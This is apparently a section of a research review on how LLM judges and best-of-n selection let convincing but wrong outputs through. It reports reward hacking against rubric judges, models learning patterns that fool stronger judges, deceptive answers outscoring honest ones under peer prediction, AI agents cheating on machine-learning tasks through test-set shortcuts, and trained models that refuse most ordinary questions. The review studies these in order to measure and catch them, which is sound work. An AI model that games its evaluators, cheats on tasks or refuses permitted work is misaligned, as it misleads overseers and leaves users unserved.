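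Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the same company had made them. Wrong labels may again explain some of this. The rates in Zhou's experiment imply that the judge and generator reached the same wrong answer in only about one in six of the cases where the judge erred, probably because a numerical answer can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice one.

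The rule also needs a single answer to match. A research report has no such answer, so comparing it with the judge's own report would again require judgement. A judge could commit in advance to a list of facts or calculations that a sound report must contain, then check the report against that list. Zhou suggests rubrics fixed in advance and executable tests, but has not tried them on open-ended tasks.

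### Held-out judges in rubric-based training

Researchers already use held-out judges in open-ended training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. A training judge checked each response against a list of criteria specific to the question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same criteria but had no influence on training.

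Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

Requiring unanimous rejection makes these figures conservative. Both training judges and one panel member are OpenAI models, so any leniency they share would hide errors from this measure. The rise is harder to interpret, because mistakes and chance fluctuations will make up more of the new credits as the model runs out of real improvements, even if its errors have not become more convincing. The reward is clearer evidence, since it kept rising under GPT-4o-mini while the panel's version levelled off.

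The panel's preference also reversed depending on whether the judges were given the criteria. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

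The criteria help explain the reversal, because about 90% of their weight rewarded responses for containing something and only 9% penalised errors or other undesirable content. A held-out judge that uses the same criteria can miss the same errors as the training judge, even if it applies them perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel agreed with human experts about as much as humans agreed with each other, but they do not rule out errors that the panel shares with the training judges.

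Direct evidence shows that such errors can affect stronger judges on open-ended tasks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, when trained for long enough against judges that reason before ruling, learned patterns that also fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. The reasoning judges worked well only if they had been trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning. That training may have passed on some of the gold-standard judge's weaknesses.

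### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

*Peer prediction* avoids asking any judge whether an answer is correct. Economists developed it to reward people for honest reports when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without and then with a second model's answer in view. The second model's score is

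log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If seeing one answer raises the probability of another from 0.2 to 0.5, the first answer scores log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, it scores about −0.69. Averaging over all pairs gives each answer a score without any labels. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict other people's mistakes on it, while a confused or deceptive answer helps less in predicting other answers.

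Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being the only one to change strategy, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The first version of the theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. A second version allows different beliefs, but requires many participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population and differ only within limits.

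The main difficulty for measuring persuasive falsehood is that a participant is "honest" in the theorems' sense if it reports the answer it actually holds, even if that answer is wrong. A generator can therefore be fully honest in this sense and still produce many persuasive falsehoods.

A shared misconception can also earn a high score, because answers that contain it help predict one another. The experiments on collusion suggest how this could happen. When the researchers instructed at least two of four participants to deceive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert still scored honest answers higher when two participants deceived, but gave mixed results when three did.

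Small experts were often better in other tests too. A direct judge did worse than random guessing when the models trying to deceive it were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the experts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and therefore scores lower.

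However, peer prediction is a weak measure of correctness. Its scores for individual answers correlated with correctness at 0.19 at most, when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, and at −0.16 when the expert had 7 billion. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. The researchers point out that the correlation between a continuous score and a yes/no label is low even when the score separates the two groups perfectly. But perfect separation would give a correlation of about 0.8 if the scores were normally distributed and half the answers were correct.

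Averages over whole subjects gave better correlations in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but the correlations were 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction can be applied to long free-form answers, but on this evidence it can't identify which reports in a selected set are false.

### What agreement and disagreement show on an open-ended task

If two judges apply the same standard to the same claim and disagree, one of them is wrong. Two judges that disagree on 30% of claims must therefore have error rates that add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Calculating this bound requires no labels, but it does not show which judge is wrong. The bound also fails if the judges understand the standard differently. For example, they may disagree over whether a report is "adequately supported" only because one judge is stricter.

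Judges that always agree may all be wrong. Their agreement is better evidence when the second judge has information that the first lacked. A judge that opens the cited papers or reruns the calculations can catch errors that judges who read only the report cannot see, no matter how many there are or which companies made them.

Comparing the judges' acceptance rates before and after selection makes them easier to interpret. If the first judge's rate rises by 20 points and the held-out judge's doesn't move, selection has probably favoured outputs that exploit the first judge's weaknesses, although the held-out judge may have failed to recognise a real improvement. If both rates rise, the outputs may have improved, or they may only have become more convincing. Both rates rose for Zhou's judges while accuracy stayed flat, and an open-ended task would have had no accuracy figure to reveal this.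 As with a flawed answer key, experts need to check outputs that every judge accepted to tell whether they are better or just more convincing.

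## Planted errors and trick questions in open-ended tasks

A report can be wrong even if every judge accepts it. But when a task has no answer key, an experimenter can still set it up so that part of the right answer is known. The simplest way is to insert an error into good work and see who notices. The experimenter can also make an answer worse in measured steps, or ask about something that does not exist, so that any details the response gives about it must be invented.

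### Questions about things that do not exist

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* includes about 300 questions of this last kind. They ask what a study found, what a law requires, what happens in a novel, who won a prize, how many people live in a town or what a company sells. Every name is built from random syllables. One question is about the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest response is that the model can't verify the item. A language model, told that the items were invented, labelled the responses.

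For comparison, the table includes the 300 factual questions mentioned in the section on gold reward models, here asked without suggesting an answer. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the two published shares.

| Generator | Invented items: made-up details | Real questions: correct | Real questions: wrong | Real questions: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 41% | 49% | 10% |
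| Llama, before training | 95% | 35% | 44% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained against Qwen proxy | 97% | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama, trained against Qwen proxy | 100% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained against Llama proxy | 17% | 21% | 12% | 67% |
| Llama, trained against Llama proxy | 30% | 2% | about 0% | 98% |

Most of the fabrication was there before training, which raised the rates by only 14 and 5 points, to 97% and 100%. Training against the Llama proxy instead cut fabrication by about 65 points in both generators.

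The models trained against the Llama proxy fabricated far less, but they had mostly stopped answering questions and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. A model that never answers has a fabrication rate of zero, just as a judge that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero. The Llama generator became nearly useless, while the Qwen generator's refusals were somewhat selective. The Qwen generator lost about half of its correct answers and three-quarters of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 46% to about 64%.

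A fairer test would pair each invented item with a real but obscure one of the same kind, because a model's refusal rate on one kind of question is a poor guide to its rate on another. The Llama generator, for example, declined to answer 98% of the ordinary questions but still made up details about 30% of the invented items.

The proxies' scores partly explain the difference. Before training, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the gold score was about 0.8 to 1.1 lower for invented details. The Llama proxy did not score invented details higher on the Qwen generator's outputs. It scored them up to 0.56 higher on the Llama generator's outputs, but training still reduced that generator's fabrication, so scores before training only imperfectly predict what training will encourage.

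These rates measure fabrication rather than persuasive falsehood, because no judge accepted or rejected the responses. They also cover only each trained model's most likely response, so they don't show what best-of-n selection would do. One could test that by asking an untrained generator the same questions many times and checking whether the responses a judge picks contain more invented details than the generator's average response.

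### Errors inserted into finished work

A planted error tests the reviewer instead of the generator. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied whether experts notice when an AI judge of teaching videos is wrong. The judge scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of teaching. The researchers planted errors by changing some of the judge's scores by at least two points, then asked 12 experts how far they agreed with each score. The experts knew that the judge could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

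The experts objected 44% of the time across 26 planted errors, and to 10% of the judge's roughly correct scores. If accepting a score counts as a positive, as it does for the other judges, their false-positive rate on planted errors was 56% and their true-positive rate was 90%. If one score in twenty were wrong, only about 19% of their objections would concern a wrong score. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% caught at a difference of two points and 55% at four.

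The researchers kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video itself. This restriction seems to matter, because it would have excluded errors like one in a biology video that placed DNA replication during cell division, when it happens beforehand. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first rated the video, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The analysis also left out six unaltered scores on which the judge was far from the reference, although these natural errors would have been the obvious comparison.

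Detection also depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. The better one caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any reversed trends. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports that a model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, and concludes that it misses plausible errors most often. With so few items, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the model also missed half of the typing errors. Still, if detection varies this much by type, an experimenter can get a high or low overall rate by choosing which errors to plant.

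Model judges are worse at detecting missing content than added or altered content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that judges spotted most inserted false findings but undercounted missing findings.

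Models detected omissions better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods still found only 37% of the notes with omissions, with 6% false alarms. This is a serious weakness for judging reports, which can also mislead by omission.

Planting an omission is hard because real notes repeat facts. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed verification, mostly because the fact was still present or the note no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues also couldn't assume that existing notes were sound, since their audit of 98 notes written by clinicians found at least one material discrepancy with the consultation in every note. If a text already has errors before one is planted, a reviewer who finds an original error may appear to have raised a false alarm.

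### Answers altered by degrees

A judge should give lower scores to answers with more errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 short, one-paragraph reference answers to search queries. A language model paraphrased each answer and then changed its facts in four cumulative steps, which produced five versions ranging from correct to mostly wrong.

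The results are given as Kendall's τ, which here is −1 if scores always fall as errors accumulate and 0 if the two are unrelated. Six language models used as judges had τ values between −0.70 and −0.86. Pipelines that split an answer into separate claims and checked each one did better, at −0.94 to −0.96. But every method had the reference answer to compare with, which a judge of an open-ended task would not have.

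A judge can also rank answers correctly and still accept wrong ones. If it scored the five versions 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87, it would order them perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would accept all of them.

In a published example, the question is whom the United States won its independence from. The first alteration moves the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August but keeps the statement that Congress had voted "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could notice this contradiction without knowing any history. The first three altered versions still correctly say that the colonies left British rule, and the fourth changes this to Spanish rule. The levels therefore track how many facts are wrong rather than whether the answer is wrong.

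Two evaluators compared some of the alterations with ones written by a human expert, without knowing which were which, and usually found both kinds equally suited to their level. That supports using a model to make the alterations, but it doesn't show that either kind resembles the errors a model makes when trying to answer correctly.

### Solutions with located flaws

A judge may reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides data for testing this. It contains long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts annotated most of the flawed solutions with the location or nature of the error. Some flaws are models' own mistakes, experts wrote others, and models introduced the rest when told to.

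The researchers asked models to classify each solution as correct or flawed and to identify any error. Another model then judged whether the error matched the one the expert had described. On the medical questions, the best result was a match in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. On graduate-level science questions, the best model identified the expert's error in 69% of flawed solutions.

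The F1 score for telling correct solutions from flawed ones combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are accepted. The best reported F1 on the science questions was 0.80. This is less impressive than it looks, because half of those solutions were correct and a judge that accepted everything would have scored 0.67.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, and human experts matched the reference description of the flaw in only 26%. Some of these flaws may be ambiguous, but the result suggests that reviewers would often miss an invalid argument in a research report when its conclusion is true.

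### Planted errors and errors that survived selection

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws are partly artificial and may differ from those produced by models trained to deceive or to win debates. The same concern applies to any selected output, because its errors are the ones a judge failed to catch, not ones an experimenter chose.

Suppose an experimenter plants 60 blatant errors and 40 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the blatant errors and 30% of the subtle ones. The reviewer's detection rate is 66%. Suppose also that the selecting judge would have accepted only 10% of the blatant errors but 75% of the subtle ones. That leaves 6 blatant errors and 30 subtle ones, and the reviewer catches only 40% of them. The rate drops because the reviewer and the judge find the same errors difficult. If their weaknesses were unrelated, selection would not lower the detection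 rate.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that a benchmark's automatic grader caught 91% of the faults that researchers planted in the actions of medical AI agents, but accepted all 38 runs in which they had removed a laboratory check. A separate rule-based checker then examined 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted. It flagged nine, and in all nine the agent had failed to retrieve a laboratory result it needed. These errors were thus much like the planted ones that the grader never caught, although the checker could flag only faults covered by its rules.

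Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, come closest to directly comparing planted errors with a model's own. They tested a score used to decide whether a system should show or withhold an answer drawn from a database. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, with 60 examples of each kind. Using the score, the system withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the answers that the model itself had got wrong.

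The score withheld 43.7% of wrong answers, and even that overstates how well it detects errors, because it also withheld 35.7% of correct answers. If we assume it would have withheld 35.7% of the wrong answers regardless of their errors, then it withheld only about 12% of the other wrong answers because they were wrong. The corresponding figures for planted errors were 70% to 100%.

The planted errors, such as a query to a table that does not exist, were the kinds the score's checks were designed to catch. The model rarely made that mistake. Its errors that were harder to catch came from misreading the question or using the wrong column or definition, which can still produce a valid query and a plausible number. A language model labelled the real errors, and a later version of it relabelled 114 answers from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so the exact gap is uncertain. The study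 shows that planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones, but it does not show how much selection adds to the difference, because no judge had selected the real errors.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, supports the same conclusion. Its judges flagged at most about a third of planted conceptual errors and accepted 90% to 97% of most models' real incorrect steps. The two figures come from different checking procedures, so the size of the difference between them means little. In the Fox study, none of the score thresholds chosen on constructed notes carried over to notes from commercial products.

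Experimenters could reduce the problem by putting planted errors through the same selection as everything else. They would mix flawed versions with a generator's ordinary candidates, let the judge choose, and give reviewers only the flawed versions that won. The reviewers' detection rate would then apply to errors that had survived that judge. None of the studies described here did this, and the method would still miss any kind of error that nobody thought to plant. *OptArgus* (2026), which concerns mathematical models of optimisation problems, partly addresses this last gap by testing an error detector on errors that 13 models made on their own, as well as on clean examples and inserted errors.

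### Checking by later outcomes

For some outputs, researchers can wait and see what happens. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards. The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ones on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

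| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although that difference was not statistically significant. The human ideas serve as a control for the stricter standard reviewers apply once there are experimental results to examine. That standard could lower both groups' scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much further.

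Selection may be part of the explanation. In the earlier ideation study, the AI system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Selecting from so many candidates favours overrated ones, as the winner's curse predicts. But the published comparison is between AI and human ideas, not between selected and unselected AI ideas, so it can't separate the effect of selection from a general tendency of AI ideas to look better than they are. Carrying out a random sample of the lower-ranked ideas as well would help to separate the two.

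This method tests outputs that a system produced itself, so it avoids the main objection to planted errors. However, reviewers still scored the finished projects, and a disappointing result may reflect poor execution or bad luck instead of a bad idea. The method is also slow and expensive. Outside an experiment, people mostly act on outputs that a judge has already approved, so later outcomes can expose some of the judge's false acceptances but provide almost no evidence about the good ideas it rejected.

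## Estimating the error rate from a few expert labels

Suppose a system has returned 5,000 research summaries, each selected from several candidates. A judge has ruled on all of them, and we can afford to have experts check a few hundred. We want to know how many of the 5,000 are convincing and wrong.

Some projects have verdicts from LLM judges but no expert labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five language models score the feedback from an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and no expert has graded that feedback yet.

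*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that even unlimited yes/no verdicts from a judge generally can't determine a system's error rate. If a judge accepts 80% of the summaries, it may be a perfect judge of a system that is right 80% of the time. Or it may accept every correct summary and 60% of the wrong ones, in which case only half of the summaries are correct. The verdicts can still be used to rank systems by accuracy if the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same for every system. Optimising against the judge breaks that condition, because it changes how often the judge accepts wrong outputs.

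### Correcting the acceptance rate

Anyone who knows the judge's two rates can solve the identity in the first section for accuracy:

accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. The two rates come from a calibration set of expert-labelled outputs.

In Zhou's self-play experiment on school mathematics, the judge's rates before training were 0.964 and 0.651, and it accepted 71.6% of the answers. The formula gives an accuracy of 21%, which matches the answer key. After training, the acceptance rate averaged 93.8% over three runs. All three runs started from the same model, so a researcher who had calibrated the judge before training would use the old rates for each of them:

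(0.938 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.92

The corrected accuracy estimate is 92%, compared with 20% when measured against the answer key, which is hardly better than using the raw acceptance rate. With these rates, each additional percentage point of acceptance raises the estimated accuracy by 3.2 points, whether the answers have improved or only become more convincing.

Lee and colleagues say that the correction remains unbiased when the calibration set differs from the outputs under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this requires the judge's verdicts to depend only on whether an output is correct. The proportion of correct answers can then differ between the two sets without biasing the estimate, but the estimate can be biased if the wrong answers under test are more plausible than those in the calibration set.

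Best-of-n selection with a yes/no judge can even produce an accuracy estimate above 100%. When n is large, the judge has accepted nearly every answer the procedure returns. With an acceptance rate of 100% and the old rates, the formula gives an accuracy of 111%, while the true figure in the theory section's example was 28%. An impossible estimate is at least a sign that the old rates no longer apply. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose cuts off values above 100%, so it is worth checking the estimate before the cutoff is applied.

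### Calibrating again after optimisation

The obvious remedy is to re-estimate the rates from the optimised outputs. Zhou published post-training rates of 0.965 and 0.906 for one of the three runs. With an accuracy of 20%, these rates imply that the judge accepted about 91.8% of the answers in that run. Applying the old rates to that acceptance figure would give an estimated accuracy of 85%, while the new rates recover the 20%.

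But experts can only estimate the new rates, which are just 5.9 points apart. The corrected accuracy comes out at 32% if the estimated false-positive rate is one point too low, and at 4% if it is one point too high.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate. When the number of verdicts is very large, it is approximately

[(1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

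where *a* is the accuracy, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the calibration set. With 300 random labels from the trained model's answers, about 240 wrong and 60 correct, the 95% margin is roughly ±50 points. The experts could instead ignore the judge and count how many of the 300 answers are correct, which gives a margin of ±4.5 points.

Even before training, with 300 labels, the correction would have had a margin of error of about ±16 points, compared with less than ±5 for a simple count. The correction can do better than counting when the judge is accurate. It can also save labels when one calibration set is reused for many later evaluations, but optimisation removes that advantage.

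Lee and colleagues also suggest labeling more of whichever kind of output, correct or wrong, adds more uncertainty to the estimate. This is easy with constructed examples, but on an open-ended task nobody knows whether an output is correct until an expert has checked it.

Recalibration is impossible for a yes/no judge that has accepted everything the procedure returns, because both rates are 100% among the returned outputs and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two rates into the estimation procedure and has a version that lets them vary between groups of outputs. That version may help with an uneven judge, but someone still has to find out the rates among the selected outputs.

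### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach starts from a random sample of the outputs whose accuracy we want to know. Experts label the sample, and the difference between their labels and the judge's verdicts serves as a correction for all the rest. This is *prediction-powered inference*. Counting "correct" and "accepted" as 1 and "wrong" and "rejected" as 0, its basic formula is

accuracy = average verdict on the unlabelled outputs + average of (label − verdict) in the labelled sample

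As an invented example, suppose that a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 selected summaries that no expert has checked. Experts label another 200, drawn at random from the same selected outputs:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong | 50 | 40 |

In this sample, 55% of the summaries were correct and the judge accepted 75%, so it overstated accuracy by 20 points. Subtracting those 20 points from 80% gives an estimate of 60%.

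This is 5 points above the experts' own count, because by chance the sample contains fewer accepted summaries than the full set does. Correct summaries are more common among accepted ones, so it makes sense to adjust upwards, but 5 points is too much for such an unreliable judge. A refined version therefore gives the adjustment a weight, λ:

accuracy = share correct in the sample + λ × (acceptance rate outside the sample − acceptance rate in the sample)

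The best weight is close to the covariance of labels and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. The standard correction uses the same formula with a weight of 1/(TPR − FPR), if TPR and FPR are estimated from the same sample.

| Method | λ | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the expert labels | 0 | 55% | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.46 | 57% | ±6.3 points |
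| Prediction-powered, basic | 1 | 60% | ±7.1 points |
| Standard correction | 2.8 | 69% | about ±15 points |

If the judge is useless, the best weight is near zero and the method relies almost entirely on the expert labels. The weight in the standard correction grows without limit as the two rates converge, which makes that method unstable.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared these methods on multiple-choice questions with known answers. One test estimated how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR of 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

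| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Standard correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Standard correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same rates for both models made the comparison worse than no correction, and the resulting narrow interval strongly favoured the wrong model. Comparing a system before and after optimisation can fail for the same reason. Only the prediction-powered estimate had the right sign, although its interval narrowly missed the true value. That miss may be due to chance in one split of the questions, since the method has little or no bias when the labelled sample is random.

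On mathematics questions, the judge's rates for the two models did not differ significantly. The true difference between the models was 0.3 points, but the standard correction with shared rates estimated it at −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference between the rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them.

### How many labels a judge can save

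The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that with yes/no verdicts and a random sample of labels, no unbiased method can make each label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. In the invented example, ρ² is 0.165, so the 200 labels are worth at most 240. More verdicts can't raise this limit.

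They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the system is right. Such a judge can therefore at most double the value of the labels.

How much a judge helps also depends on which kind of mistake it makes. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a judge agrees with the truth on 90% of its outputs. If all of the judge's mistakes are false rejections, ρ² is 0.44, and each label gives as much precision as up to 1.8 labels would without the judge. If all of its mistakes are false acceptances, it must have accepted everything, so its verdicts don't reduce the number of labels needed. Persuasive falsehoods are false acceptances, so a judge can have a high agreement rate and still be useless for counting them.

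Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. When the judge gave yes/no verdicts, the possible saving was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead increased the saving somewhat, but it stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models.

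The limit is looser for a judge that is better at its task than the system is. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the maximum is a factor of four. By the published rates in Zhou's experiment, the ordinary judge's verdicts correlated with the truth at about 0.28 before training and 0.09 afterwards, so 300 labels would have been worth about 326 before training and 302 afterwards. When the same judge solved each problem itself and compared answers, the correlation was about 0.96, and each label would have been worth more than ten. However, that judge was a far better solver than the generator.

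### Sample sizes

If a share p of the outputs is wrong, a simple random sample needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

labels for a given margin at 95% confidence. The number is largest when p is 50%, where it is about 96 labels for ±10 points and 385 for ±5. If about 20% of the outputs are wrong, 246 labels are enough for ±5.

A margin of ±5 points is of little use when errors are rare. If experts find no errors in 100 random outputs, the true rate could be as high as 3%. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to check about 300 random outputs and find no errors. All of these figures depend on the labels being right, and a larger sample doesn't correct for errors that experts miss.

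Measuring the effect of selection takes more labels because the effect is a difference between two error rates. With independent samples and rates near 50%, a margin of ±5 points requires about 770 labels each for selected and unselected outputs. Using the same prompts for both groups usually reduces the number needed, since some of the variation between prompts cancels out.

Labels on several claims from one report give less information than the same number of labels on claims from different reports, because a weak report tends to contain several errors. If the correlation between claims in the same report is 0.1, ten claims from each report carry about as much information as 5.3 independent ones. Labeling difficult work can also take a prohibitive amount of expert time. Each First Proof solution took a day and a half of expert time, and at that rate 385 labels would require nearly 580 working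 days.

Experts can sample only from the accepted outputs if the aim is just to estimate how common persuasive falsehoods are, because a rejected output can't be one. They then multiply the share they find wrong by the acceptance rate. In the invented example, experts found that 50 of the 150 accepted summaries were wrong. Multiplying one third by the 80% acceptance rate gives about 27%, the estimated share of selected summaries that are persuasive falsehoods. Experts can't calculate the judge's false-positive rate from this sample, because that rate also depends on how many wrong outputs the judge rejected.

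### Which outputs to label

The labelled sample must come from the outputs that the system returns, selected from the same number of attempts, n. Labels on first attempts measure only how much the judge overrates first attempts. In Zhou's programming experiment, the judge overestimated accuracy by 20 percentage points with one program per problem. With sixteen programs per problem, it accepted about 88% of the selected programs. Subtracting 20 points would give an accuracy of about 68%, but only 29% passed the hidden tests. Prediction-powered inference would be wrong in the same way if its labels came from first attempts.

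Some labels can be reused across a curve over several values of n. If a judge scores candidates without ties, the best of sixteen is also the best of the first eight half the time. Once the selected outputs at n = 8 are labelled, only about half of the prompts need new labels at n = 16. Labels on first attempts can rarely be reused, because the first attempt is the best of sixteen only one time in sixteen.

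Having experts label only the outputs on which two judges disagree is a good way to find mistakes, since at least one judge must be wrong about each. It is a poor way to estimate how common mistakes are, because the judges can also agree on an output that is wrong. Suppose two judges agree on 900 of 1,000 outputs and disagree on 100, and that 180 of the agreed outputs and 50 of the disputed ones are wrong. Experts who see only the disputed outputs will find that half are wrong. The true rate is 23%, but the experts can't estimate it from their labels because they saw none of the outputs that contain the other 180 errors.

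They can correct for this by also labelling a random sample of the agreed outputs and weighting each label by the number of outputs it represents. Suppose they label all 100 disputed outputs and find 50 errors, then label 90 of the 900 agreed outputs and find 18. Each of those 90 labels counts ten times, so the estimated error rate is (50 + 180)/1,000, or 23%. The margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, compared with about ±5 if they had labelled 190 outputs drawn at random from the whole set. Most of the uncertainty comes from the agreed outputs, so labelling more disputed ones does little to reduce it.

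*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to measure how often AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks. Each task contains a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on fresh data. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs and, on average, classified 57.1% as cheating. The paper also reports that human annotations support the judges' classifications.

The usefulness of such a check on the 57.1% cheating rate depends on which runs people read. The judges disagreed on about 80 of the 1,258 runs. If people settled only those disputes, and all the agreed verdicts were right, the rate could end up anywhere between about 54% and 60%. Any mistake both judges made would stay in the total. Disputed runs are also unrepresentative, because the judges agreed least on the one task whose data contained no real pattern to learn. A third judge, from a company whose models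 were not under test, agreed with each of the two on at least 93% of runs, but all three could still share an error.

For these tasks, the drop in score on fresh data is a better standard than agreement, since a cheating solution should do much worse there. Scores did drop much more for runs that the judges classified as cheating. But the judges had seen the scores on fresh data before classifying the runs, so Prasad and colleagues treat this result as a check of coherence, not as independent validation.

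### Overall correlation and correlation within a prompt

A single correlation between judge and experts can also be misleading, as Landesberg's March 2026 test showed (see the first section). With GPT-5 as the judge, the correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Using the judge to choose among four answers achieved only 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

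Differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. These shares imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall agreement of 0.47. The remaining 0.41 came from agreement on which prompts had better answers on average.

The reference was a score between 0 and 1 that came with each answer in a dataset based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Landesberg took these scores as given, and the study does not link them to expert rulings on correctness. The results therefore show how well the judge identified the better-scoring answer, which may not have been the more accurate one. The candidates also came from several model setups, whereas ordinary best-of-n draws them all from one.

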